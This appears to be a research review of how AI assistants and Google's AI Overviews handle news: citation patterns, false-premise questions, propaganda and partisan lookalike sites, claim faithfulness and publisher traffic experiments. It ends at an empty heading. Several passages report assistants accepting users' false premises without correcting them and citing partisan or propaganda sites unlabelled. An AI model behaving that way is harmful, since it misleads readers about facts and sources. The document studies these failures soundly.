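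In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, two of the researchers attribute these differences to law and business as much as to technology. The BBC tells AI crawlers to stay off its site and has threatened AI companies with legal action. A company that obeys will cite the BBC less, however good its search is. Grok 4's high rate may only reflect more aggressive crawling, since xAI has no publicly known agreement with the BBC. A high citation rate is normally good because it credits the people who did the work, but here it may also reflect disregard for the BBC's wishes.

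Claude and GPT-5 still answered 90% and 85% of the questions correctly, so they must have found the facts elsewhere. The study does not establish whether those other outlets did their own reporting or rewrote the BBC's. If they rewrote it, the answers relied on BBC journalism without linking to it, and a reader tracing a claim would reach only the rewritten version.

Links were a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The researchers asked the assistants to cite any sources they used. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers, the second-highest rate, but ranked fifth of the six assistants for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited least often, in 85% of its answers, and ranked third. Six assistants are too few to measure a relationship between citing and accuracy. The researchers also only counted links, whereas the broadcasters had also rated whether each page supported the claim beside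 it.

### Questions with a falsehood inside

Users also misremember names, mix up events and repeat false claims. To imitate this, the researchers took questions from the North American service over four days and changed one fact in each. They added a sixth option that let the assistant reject the question, such as "None of the above", and asked each of four assistants 100 of these questions.

One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson. GPT-5 replied that Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. and picked the closest option. That name is correct for the son, but a reader would be left believing that the son was dead.

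Accuracy fell sharply for all four assistants, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of questions in which the assistant openly pointed out or corrected the false statement.

| Assistant | Ordinary questions right | False-premise questions right | Falsehood spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
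| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

Spotting the falsehood and choosing the right answer were separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude noticed about four falsehoods in five but then often chose a wrong option. Grok 4 noticed fewer but answered most accurately. The researchers credit its search, which often brought back the true facts even when Grok 4 did not point out that the question contradicted them. GPT-5 did badly at both, and its 19% accuracy was barely above the 17% expected from random guessing among six options.

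For a chat user, the last column probably matters more than the one before it. An assistant that writes that Jesse Jackson Jr. is alive has corrected the user, even if it then picks the wrong letter. By that measure, Claude would have been more useful than its 46% suggests, and Grok 4 less useful than its 70%, because some of Grok 4's right answers left the user's mistake uncorrected.

No one knows how often people ask such questions. CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India and found that many ask a chatbot to check a story they do not believe. Those users state their doubt openly, which gives the assistant a reason to look for contrary evidence. In the Stanford questions, the error appeared in a passing phrase, as it would if someone had confused a father with his son. Suzgun and colleagues treat the results as a stress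 test, not an estimate of everyday performance, because they used only one method of inserting errors and tested only in English.

### Evidence on newer assistants

Nobody seems to have repeated the Stanford test on newer models. The most recent of the six models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, dates from December 2025. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2 when the researchers tested GPT-5, so the results may have been somewhat unfair to OpenAI even at the time.

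The closest thing to an update on false premises is a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories. One neutrally asked whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had and asked why. Six chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, averaged over both kinds of question. NPR counted a reply as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. For example, after Russian shelling damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery, all six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed it.

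Three-quarters is better than any of the four assistants achieved in the Stanford test, but the improvement may be due more to the questions than to the models. A false story that a government spreads widely tends to attract fact checks, which an assistant can find, but no newspaper had reason to publish a denial that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died. Google, whose products did well in NPR's test, objected that such questions are rare in normal use, and the same objection applies to the Stanford set.

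A published fact check doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles debunking them.

An automated test could keep pace with new models better than one-off studies do. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) uses software to write new questions from recent news articles, so anyone can repeat the test when a new model appears. Its questions are harder to look up than Stanford's because they require several searches and page visits. People verified a subset of the questions.

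### Why the two audits look so different

The Stanford researchers asked for one detail and checked it against an answer key. The European broadcasters asked open questions, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, and had journalists rate the whole answer. An answer can pass one test and fail the other. The reply about Indian seafarers failed at Stanford because its number did not match the article, but it would probably have passed the broadcasters' sourcing rules because the linked page supported the claim. A correct number without a link to a specific page would have received full marks at Stanford, but the broadcasters would have recorded a significant issue.

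The two studies' results nearly match where their questions are similar. The broadcasters' list also included some questions with a single short answer. On one of these, about the World Cup, 9% of answers had a significant issue other than sourcing, which is close to the error rates of the better assistants in the Stanford test.

Without multiple-choice options, about 30% of the answers in the Stanford test were wrong, while the broadcasters found significant accuracy problems in 20% of theirs. This does not mean that assistants got worse between 2025 and 2026, because the two studies judged accuracy differently. The Stanford test graded each answer on one obscure detail, and the broadcasters' 20% leaves out minor inaccuracies.

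The broadcasters' test lifted the BBC's crawler blocks, but they stayed in place for the Stanford test, which put the companies that respect them at a disadvantage. But the BBC is large and well known, and many other outlets cover the same stories, so an assistant might do worse on a question from a small local newspaper.

The Stanford results are the better evidence on whether an assistant can find a particular fact within hours, and on which languages it searches badly. They provide little evidence on whether an answer to "why did this happen?" is fair or complete, which the broadcasters' journalists did judge. Neither study compares assistants with people. Suzgun and colleagues could not organise human readers quickly enough to answer the same questions on the same day, so it is unknown how many of the 2,100 a person with an ordinary search engine would have got right.

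## Which sources the answers rest on: Google's summaries, propaganda and partisan sites

Google's AI Overviews reach more people than any AI assistant, but neither the European broadcasters nor the Stanford researchers tested them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, audited them. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, its software collected the searches Google listed as trending in the United States and ran them on Google, for a total of 55,393 searches. It saved each AI Overview, the ordinary results on the same page, and the text of the pages the Overview cited.

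### When a summary appears

An AI Overview appeared on 13.7% of the searches, including 64.7% of those worded as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Overviews appeared more often on searches that began with "how" (84%) or "why" (73%) than on those that began with "who" (48%). They were also less common on searches about politics (7.5%) and law and government (9.6%) than on those about health (26.6%) and hobbies (46.1%). Google says that it holds AI Overviews back on sensitive or fast-moving topics, but it does not publish its criteria.

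The 13.7% figure is for trending searches, about half of which concerned sport and only 8% of which were questions. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran about 11,400 queries from existing collections of real searches and got an AI Overview for 67% of them in the United States in 2025. Two-thirds of their queries were questions, which makes the two studies' results closer than they look. For questions alone, Aral and colleagues found a rate of 74% across seven countries, compared with 65% in the Washington University study. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type a full question tend to know less about the subject and rely more on the answer. If so, Google shows its summaries most often to the people least able to spot a mistake.

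### Which pages the summaries cite

The AI Overviews in the Washington University sample cited 61,212 links, typically eight per summary. Google describes the summaries as drawing on "top web results", but 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. The extra searches Google runs before writing an answer probably explain much of this. The sources missing from the first page were slightly more credible on average than the other cited sources, and only 3% of them were social media or video pages, compared with 19% of the others. Readers who open the links may find decent sources that they would not have found on the first page.

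The sources also changed from day to day. When the same search produced an AI Overview on two different dates, the two summaries shared on average only about 16% of their combined links. Trending stories develop quickly, so some of that change is desirable. But two people who look up the same story a day apart will mostly get different evidence without knowing it.

The two studies seem to conflict on how varied the sources are. In the Washington University sample, the ten most-cited sites received 30% of the links in AI Overviews, while the ten most common sites on the first page of results received 55% of the links there. By that measure, the summaries draw on a wider range of sites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary results did to the 1,000 most visited sites, and less often to smaller ones. Both findings can be true if the summaries spread their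 links across many well-known sites. That would help readers who want a second opinion, but it wouldn't help small local newspapers.

Aral and colleagues also compared the content of the summaries and the search results. They converted each sentence of an AI Overview, and each extract on a results page, into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the distance between every pair. The statements in the summaries were closer in meaning on every topic. The gap remained when the researchers used software to reword a quarter of the texts in a uniform style. However, a single answer to one question should be coherent, and some of the variety on a results page comes from irrelevant results, which the measure can't distinguish from useful disagreement.

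Some summaries gave no sources. In the 2025 data, AI Overviews showed citations for 92% of ordinary queries but for only 50% of queries about Covid. The Covid set had only 74 queries, though the researchers ran it in many countries. By spring 2026, every AI Overview in the Washington University sample had at least one citation.

### Two verdicts on the quality of the sources

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search results, while Xu and colleagues, using a different measure, found the reverse. Aral and colleagues relied on Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates outlets as high, medium or low credibility, and combined the medium and low groups. The service had rated only 18.7% of the sites that AI Overviews cited and 20.8% of the sites in the ordinary results.

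Xu and colleagues scored sources from 0 to 1 by combining several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Scores were available for 60% of the links in AI Overviews and 49% of those in the search results. AI Overviews averaged 0.732 and the first page of results 0.611. AI Overviews' lead depends on how far down the page a reader looks, as the table shows. The figures for AI Overviews vary slightly between rows because each row includes only searches where both the AI Overview and the results had scored links.

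| Ordinary results counted | AI Overview's sources | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The top search result is a slightly better source than the average one cited in an AI Overview. The AI Overviews' sources are better on average only when the comparison includes search results that few people reach.

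Xu and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier study to that study's coarse categories. Their own checks suggest that this is not the main reason, because AI Overviews still scored higher under Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings. But when they kept only the sites that one of two other rating systems also covered, the AI Overviews' lead on their own score fell from 0.12 to less than 0.01. Those sites scored about 0.8 on average, so few of them can have been social media platforms. Half of all the links on the first page led to such platforms, compared with 14% of the links in AI Overviews. The summaries' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from citing Facebook, Instagram and YouTube less often, and hardly at all from choosing better news outlets.

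If AI Overviews and the links below them differ little in the news outlets they cite, a study using other queries, countries and dates could easily find a small difference in the other direction. Even a small difference can be statistically significant in a sample as large as the 2.8 million results that Aral and colleagues collected. Current evidence gives readers little reason to expect better or worse journalism behind an AI Overview than behind the links below it.

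### Checking 98,020 claims

A summary can cite credible sources and still misreport them, so Xu and colleagues tested how well AI Overviews matched the pages they cited. They used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, to split each summary into single claims that make sense on their own. From a summary about the 2026 draft in American football, for example, it extracted separate claims about the dates, the venues, the starting time of each round and the television channels. Summaries contained about 13 claims on average. The model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the summary cited and gave it one of five labels.

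| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Vague | 4.4% | The Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a cited page gives for the previous year |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, though one cited page gives 2023 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, when the cited page says it loops around without entering orbit |
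| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions |

The ambiguous and incorrect claims together make up the 4.1% that conflicted with a cited page. An ambiguous claim may well be true, but the problem is that the summary gives the reader one version when the pages disagree, much as GPT-5 did with the share of seafarers who are Indian.

Two people checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 98. Both mistakes favored Google. The first step, extracting claims, was less complete. In a sample of 100 summaries, only 24 of the 1,379 claims the model extracted were faulty, but it missed 273 facts, so about one fact in six went unchecked.

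The 7.0% of claims that the model did not find on the cited pages are not necessarily false. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, for example. Some of the claims may have been on a cited page, because the software did not open links to social media and video sites. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from summaries that cited at least one such site. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the total share of faulty claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Pages can also change after Google writes a summary and before a researcher reads them. Only 48% of the claims about climate passed, mostly because the summaries gave live temperatures and forecasts that the weather sites had since updated.

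In another respect, the test was lenient, because a claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. A reader might have to open all eight pages to find the support. The test also did not check whether the pages were accurate.

Errors look rarer when counted per claim than per answer. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims in the AI Overviews, but only 42% of the Overviews had support for every claim. In the median summary, about one claim in fifteen was faulty. The broadcasters rated whole answers, so the 31% of answers they found to have a serious sourcing problem can't be compared with the 11% of claims that lacked support.

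Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and the faithfulness of claims are largely independent. Their results by topic suggest some link, since shopping and technology score low on both. But science had the most credible sources of the 19 topics, and a larger share of its claims were unfaithful than in health or politics. Citing better outlets would not remove the errors a model makes when it writes.

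### Foreign propaganda

Trending searches seldom involve a deliberately planted lie. The NPR and NewsGuard test used 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. Abu-Fadel reports that the six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the four search engines failed to do so on 18 of 120 results pages (15%).

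The search engines had an easier test than the chatbots, because NPR failed a results page only if all its relevant links gave false information. A page with several false reports and one accurate one could pass. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories outright, and nearly a fifth of their answers fell between a debunking and a failure.

The 62 AI summaries above the search results did worst, although they still debunked most of the stories. Their quality depended on the company. Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Microsoft's Bing showed summaries for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google showed summaries far more often than in the Washington University audit, where 7.5% of political searches brought one up. NPR typed full questions, and many of its false stories were weeks or months old, so Google's caution about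 politics may depend a good deal on how people phrase a search.

Google replied that many of the answers NPR had marked as failures still gave useful context and links. Microsoft said that its answers draw on search results and encouraged users to check the sources. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, was more impressed, telling NPR that if three-quarters of students with a search engine had got the questions right, "you would be ecstatic." He often starts with a chatbot when he does not know a subject, partly because it can find debunkings in other languages. This adds variety to the sources he sees, which is surprising given how heavily the assistants in the Stanford test relied on English pages.

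Chatbots' success at rejecting false stories depends partly on the work of fact-checkers. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested models on false stories that had little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest, Abu-Fadel reports.

Propagandists can exploit that dependence by publishing a great deal on subjects that few others cover. A commentary in Lawfare describes state outlets that imitate legitimate media and tailor their stories to search engines, often to reach AI models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aims to influence chatbots rather than readers. When asked the question about a Taiwanese petition that DeepSeek got wrong, Copilot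 cited AmigoNews.net, an English-language site with a false story about eight million signatures. NewsGuard says the site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that the French government uncovered.

A system can also credit a false story to an outlet that never published it. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. The attribution would have given readers who trust Le Point more reason to believe the claim.

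Other studies report much more propaganda in chatbot answers, mainly because they count different things. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found state-aligned sources in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). An answer can cite Iranian state media for what Iran's government says without repeating a falsehood, so that figure measures exposure to such outlets, not deception by them. In NewsGuard's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time and seven Chinese ones 53% of the time. The Chinese chatbots did worse mainly because they often declined to answer, which leaves readers uninformed but does not give them the false story.

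### Partisan sites that look like local news

Political groups in the United States also run sites that resemble local newspapers, a practice critics call "pink slime". These sites are older than AI assistants, and the Tow Center has tracked them since 2019. The Columbia Journalism Review described one network, Metric Media, that had nearly 1,300 sites and received money from organisations tied to conservative donors.

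In September 2026, before the midterm elections, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit of seven chatbots in Politico Magazine. They used election prompts involving 12 partisan sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer labeled a cited site as partisan. About one answer in 13 (7.7%) named no source in its text except a partisan site.

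ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 71% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29%. Copilot and Perplexity did so in 54%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 42% and Meta AI in 38%. With 24 answers from each chatbot, a single answer moves these figures by about four points, so only the larger gaps are meaningful. The prompts involved 12 particular sites, so the overall rate of 48.2% does not estimate how often an ordinary voter would come across such a site.

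Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the imbalance may be because networks that publish more are cited more, whatever their politics.

Readers can't tell from these sites' names who runs them. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and the Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. The Juneau Independent, a local outlet, reported who was behind both sites and had to explain that it had no connection with the Alaska Independent. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* found that One Nation ran at least six such sites in states with important Senate races. One of them, New Hampshire Daily, calls itself "an independent news organization". One Nation had spent between $198,900 and $274,640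 promoting the sites.

NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, including a browser extension that shows them inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so an audit that finds missing labels also advertises its product. NPR, which doesn't sell ratings, reached a similar result with its own questions. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a network of lookalike sites in 19 answers about competitive House races, about half of those NPR collected. When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann.

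The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat. Each candidate is also the sole subject of a second site, which carries opinion articles urging people to vote for them. NPR could not find out who runs any of the sites.

### Several names, one source

None of these tests measured whether sources were independent. An answer that cited the Beacon and its companion site would list two sources where there may be only one. The Washington University audit counted domains, and Aral and colleagues measured differences in wording. A network that publishes the same message under 37 names would look varied by domain count, and could look varied in wording if the message were rephrased for each site.

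Credibility scores help little with sites like these. The score that Xu and colleagues used covers 60% of the links in AI Overviews, and new sites are likely to be among the other 40%. The Alaska Independent, for example, registered its web address only on 30 May 2026. Checking claims against sources doesn't expose these sites either, since a summary that accurately reported the Beacon's account of McCann would get the label "clear".

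The chatbots' skill with propaganda may not help with partisan sites either, because a site can promote one candidate by publishing only true statements about them and ignoring the others, which leaves a fact-checker nothing to debunk. Readers need to know who published the praise, and in NewsGuard's audit the chatbots almost never told them. Both election tests covered only chatbots, so they don't show whether a search engine would have ranked the same sites as highly. A search engine would not have labelled the sites either, but a reader who opened the Beacon could have noticed that it wrote about only one candidate.

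These sites also make their money differently from ordinary publishers. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. The true share is higher because they counted the social media pages they did not open as having no ads. The measured share ranged from 63% for hobbies to 27% for travel, where many good sites depend on subscriptions or other income. Google's own sponsored results appeared on only 2.2% of the pages with an AI Overview, but that figure is weak evidence about Google's income because the sample contained few searches by people who wanted to buy something.

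A publisher funded by advertising earns nothing from a citation that nobody opens. One Nation and state propaganda networks do not need visits to pay for their articles, so a fall in clicks would cost them much less than it would cost a newspaper.

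## The experiment that removed AI summaries from Google Search

Publishers believe AI Overviews reduce visits to their sites, and Google denies it. Both sides can cite traffic figures, but no traffic figure shows how many visits publishers would have received without the summaries.

### Why traffic figures could not settle the dispute

PPC Land, a trade publication for online advertisers, lists the results of several marketing companies that compared clicks before and after AI Overviews spread. Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, put the loss of clicks for top-ranked pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and at 58% in February 2026. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that the click rate on searches with an AI Overview fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. Over the same period, ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users and Google kept changing its rankings and page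 layout. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from that of the summaries.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, of Google searches with and without an AI summary. For the study, 900 American adults let software record their browsing throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They opened a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% against 16%).

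Google chooses which searches get a summary, and it favours long queries and full questions. People might click less on such searches anyway, for example because a line of text in the results already answers them. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording and length of each query and each person's habits, and the gap in clicks remained. They still make no causal claim, since searches can differ in unrecorded ways. They also did not see the panelists' original results pages, so they reran the searches on 10 and 11 April and assumed that those showing a summary had also shown one in March. Because they matched clicks only to the first three sources in each summary, the 1% figure for clicks on sources may be slightly low.

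Google rejected the results, telling Search Engine Roundtable that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and did not represent search traffic.

### How the experiment worked

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University avoided the problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) by randomly choosing who saw the summaries. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in what they search for, how much they use ChatGPT and how readily they click. Anything Google changed during the experiment reached both groups, so a difference in clicks too large to be chance must come from the summaries.

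The researchers recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine, Chrome as their only browser and a desktop computer for general browsing. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 took part. The researchers excluded 19 people who rated search results for Google.

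Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks. For 396 people it did nothing else. For another 374 it deleted the AI Overview whenever Google produced one and moved the other results up to fill the space. It still recorded when Google had produced one, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups. The remaining 295 people went to AI Mode for every search.

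More than 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards they had noticed no change or were unsure, so few can have changed their behaviour because they knew what the study was testing. Searches where Google produced no summary provided another check. The extension had nothing to remove from them, and the two groups clicked about equally often.

Before collecting any results, the researchers listed the outcomes they would measure in a public registry, under the title *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). This makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterward. They recruited far fewer than the roughly 1,500 participants they had planned for, but by their calculation 125 people per group was enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicking.

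### Fewer clicks, and the same number of ad clicks

Google produced an AI Overview on about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary made 0.37 clicks to other websites per search, compared with 0.62 when the extension removed it. Searches ended without a click to any website 73% of the time with the summary and 54% of the time without it.

These figures come from the June revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, which reports a 39.8% loss of clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. The 34.5% is a relative increase, as the share of searches without a click rose 19 percentage points from 54%. The April draft gave 38% and 33%, based on 0.38 clicks per search with AI Overviews and 0.61 without them for the first figure. Some later papers, including the audit by Xu and colleagues, quote the older numbers.

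The loss across all searches was smaller because most searches brought up no summary. A loss of 0.25 clicks on 41% of searches averages out to about 0.10 clicks per search. The control group averaged 0.53 clicks per search, so it would have averaged about 0.63 without summaries, a loss of roughly 16%. The overall loss will grow if Google shows summaries more often.

Many searches end without a click for reasons unrelated to AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a public website. In the experiment, half of the searches by people who saw no summaries also ended that way.

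The April draft also gives some support to Pew's method. People in the control group averaged 0.63 clicks per search without a summary and 0.38 with one. This simple comparison, the kind Pew made, gives almost the same loss of clicks as the experiment. Researchers had to remove the summaries to learn that people evidently would not have clicked much less on those searches anyway, at least in this sample.

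People clicked on an ad about once in every 50 searches with or without summaries, though ad clicks were too rare for the experiment to detect a small effect. The result still casts doubt on some earlier industry figures. Seer found that ad clicks had fallen by 68% on searches with summaries, more than ordinary clicks had. If summaries do not affect ad clicks, something else reduced them in Seer's data, and it may have reduced ordinary clicks too.

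### The top of the page

More than 87% of the AI Overviews appeared at the top of the page, and these accounted for almost all of the effect. Removing a summary from the top raised clicks by 88%, which means the summary had cut them by about 47%. Removing one from lower down made no measurable difference. The first ordinary result gained the most when the summary was removed, and the second and third gained less.

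This suggests that people read whatever comes first, but it doesn't prove that moving the summaries down would restore the clicks, because Google chooses the position and may put a summary lower when people want a particular website. Removing the summary added 0.26 clicks per search on informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. It had no clear effect on searches for a particular site or for something to buy, though there were far fewer of these.

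Summaries reduced clicks more among people over 37 (by 0.32 per search) than among younger people (by 0.18). The effect was also larger among people who felt comfortable with AI tools, but it did not differ much by sex or race.

The links inside the summaries made up for few of the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen write that these links produced about 8% of clicks, a result similar to Pew's. At 0.37 clicks per search, that is about three clicks on a cited source for every 100 summaries, compared with Pew's one in 100 visits. Some sites do better. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that withdrew from Google's AI features to find out how many clicks they had been sending it. One site can't show what is typical, and the estimate covers AI Mode as well as the summaries.

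### Satisfaction and the quality of visits

Google's main defence of AI Overviews is that the visits they remove were of little value. For example, a publisher gains little when someone opens a page only to check an actor's age. If the summaries removed mostly such visits, the remaining visits would be longer on average, and the group without summaries would have more short visits.

Agarwal and Sen tested this by measuring how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left a page within ten seconds without doing anything on it, and how long they stayed. None differed between the groups. The visits that the summaries prevented were apparently about as long and as engaged as the ones that still took place.

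People were also equally satisfied with and without the summaries. In the survey after the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about four out of five. Radsch (2026) concludes in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that AI Overviews give users nothing. Radsch directs a media policy centre at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and was the discussant in a webinar on the paper about the experiment.

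The survey does not support such a strong conclusion. Agarwal told Seufert in the podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that people may forget a small convenience when asked about it two weeks later. The survey also had no question about whether people had found the right answer. If they were just as satisfied after opening fewer pages, the summaries may have saved them some effort. Agarwal's explanation is that people read a summary when Google shows them one and don't miss it when it is gone.

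The survey could detect larger differences, such as a strong dislike of AI Mode. People sent there for every search rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group on a five-point scale. They also clicked less, 0.36 times per search against 0.53 for the control group, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who remained are not a random group, and Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory. People who choose AI Mode may like it much more. 9to5Google mentions a survey in which 66% of respondents found it more helpful than traditional search.

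### A second experiment

In August 2026, Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and three colleagues published a preregistered experiment on Google Search with 1,100 participants. According to *Examining New Research*, a search marketer's summary (Lazuk, 2026), removing AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the rate of clicks to outside websites by 8.8 percentage points. Sending people to AI Mode alone lowered it by 18.8 points, with fewer clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia.

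Users again responded poorly to AI Mode. It reduced their trust and satisfaction, and their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points. Some complained that it was hard to reach the website they wanted. People spent longer on each session in AI Mode but had fewer sessions.

Agarwal and Sen also repeated their test with the roughly 60% of participants who kept the extension after the two weeks ended. They swapped the groups, so that people who had been seeing summaries no longer saw them. Sen told Seufert that clicks again rose when the summaries disappeared. All three tests, run by two teams, found an effect in the same direction. The sizes are harder to compare, because Wang and colleagues measured the share of searches with a click, while Agarwal and Sen's main figure is the number of clicks.

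### What happened to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines what happened to the traffic of an actual website, which experiments with a thousand people can't show. It studies Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of the visits that search engines send to its articles. The study uses the gap between Google's introduction of AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and the start of their default rollout in the European Union in early 2025. About 40% of the traffic to English Wikipedia comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe.

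The researchers matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and compared the months before May 2024 with the rest of that year. Monthly visits from search engines to the average English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559 (15.7%). Visits to the average German article fell by 10.8%, although few of its readers can have seen AI Overviews. If visits to the English articles had fallen at the German rate, the average would have been about 3,764 a month. The actual average was 5.45% lower, which the researchers attribute to the summaries. The same calculation with about 530,000 French articles gives a loss of 4.82%.

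About two-thirds of the fall in English traffic probably had causes other than the summaries, but without the German articles it would have been easy to blame the summaries for all of it. The 5.45% and 4.82% figures come from the revision of 27 October 2026. An earlier version put the loss at about 15%, and papers that used it, again including the audit by Xu and colleagues, still quote that figure.

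Wikipedia's 5% loss and the experiment's 40% measure different things. The experiment counted only searches on which Google produced a summary. The Wikipedia figure covers all visits from search engines to English articles, including those from Britain or India, those from Bing, and those from the many American searches that brought up no summary. If a summary cuts clicks by 40% wherever it appears, and 40% of the traffic is American, a total loss of 5% would mean that Google showed summaries on about a third of the American searches that would have led to Wikipedia. Pew found summaries on a smaller share of all searches, 18%, in March 2025, but people go to Wikipedia mostly for information, and informational searches bring up summaries more often.

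The Wikipedia estimate is weaker than the experiments because it assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in step without the summaries. If Americans took up chatbots faster than Germans in 2024, the estimate would wrongly include that difference as a loss to AI Overviews. The researchers found that their result holds if the trends diverged after May 2024 by up to 40% of the largest change between the two editions before that date, or 35% for French, which is not a wide margin. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a loss of 16.5%, so the choice of language matters a good deal. The researchers treat the Japanese result only as support for the direction of the effect.

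Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the study's measure of referrals. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point to Reddit as a site that seems to have gained, since its communities received more comments, from more people, after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit seldom ranks near the top of the ordinary results, but the summaries cite it often, so it had fewer clicks to lose and could gain more readers.

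### How often people say they click

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through to the original source from an AI chatbot, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, only about 9% of whom use chatbots for news. Among those users, about 44% say they always or often click through.

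Most of the gap between chatbots and search engines therefore comes from how few people use chatbots for news. The survey found no sign that chatbot users click much less than people who search, although both groups reported their own habits.

The 44% and Pew's 1% can both be right. Pew recorded what people did each time they saw an AI Overview, usually during an ordinary search on any subject. The Reuters Institute asked people who had chosen to use a chatbot for news what they usually do, and someone who opens a source for one answer in ten might honestly say "often".

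### Google's claims against the evidence

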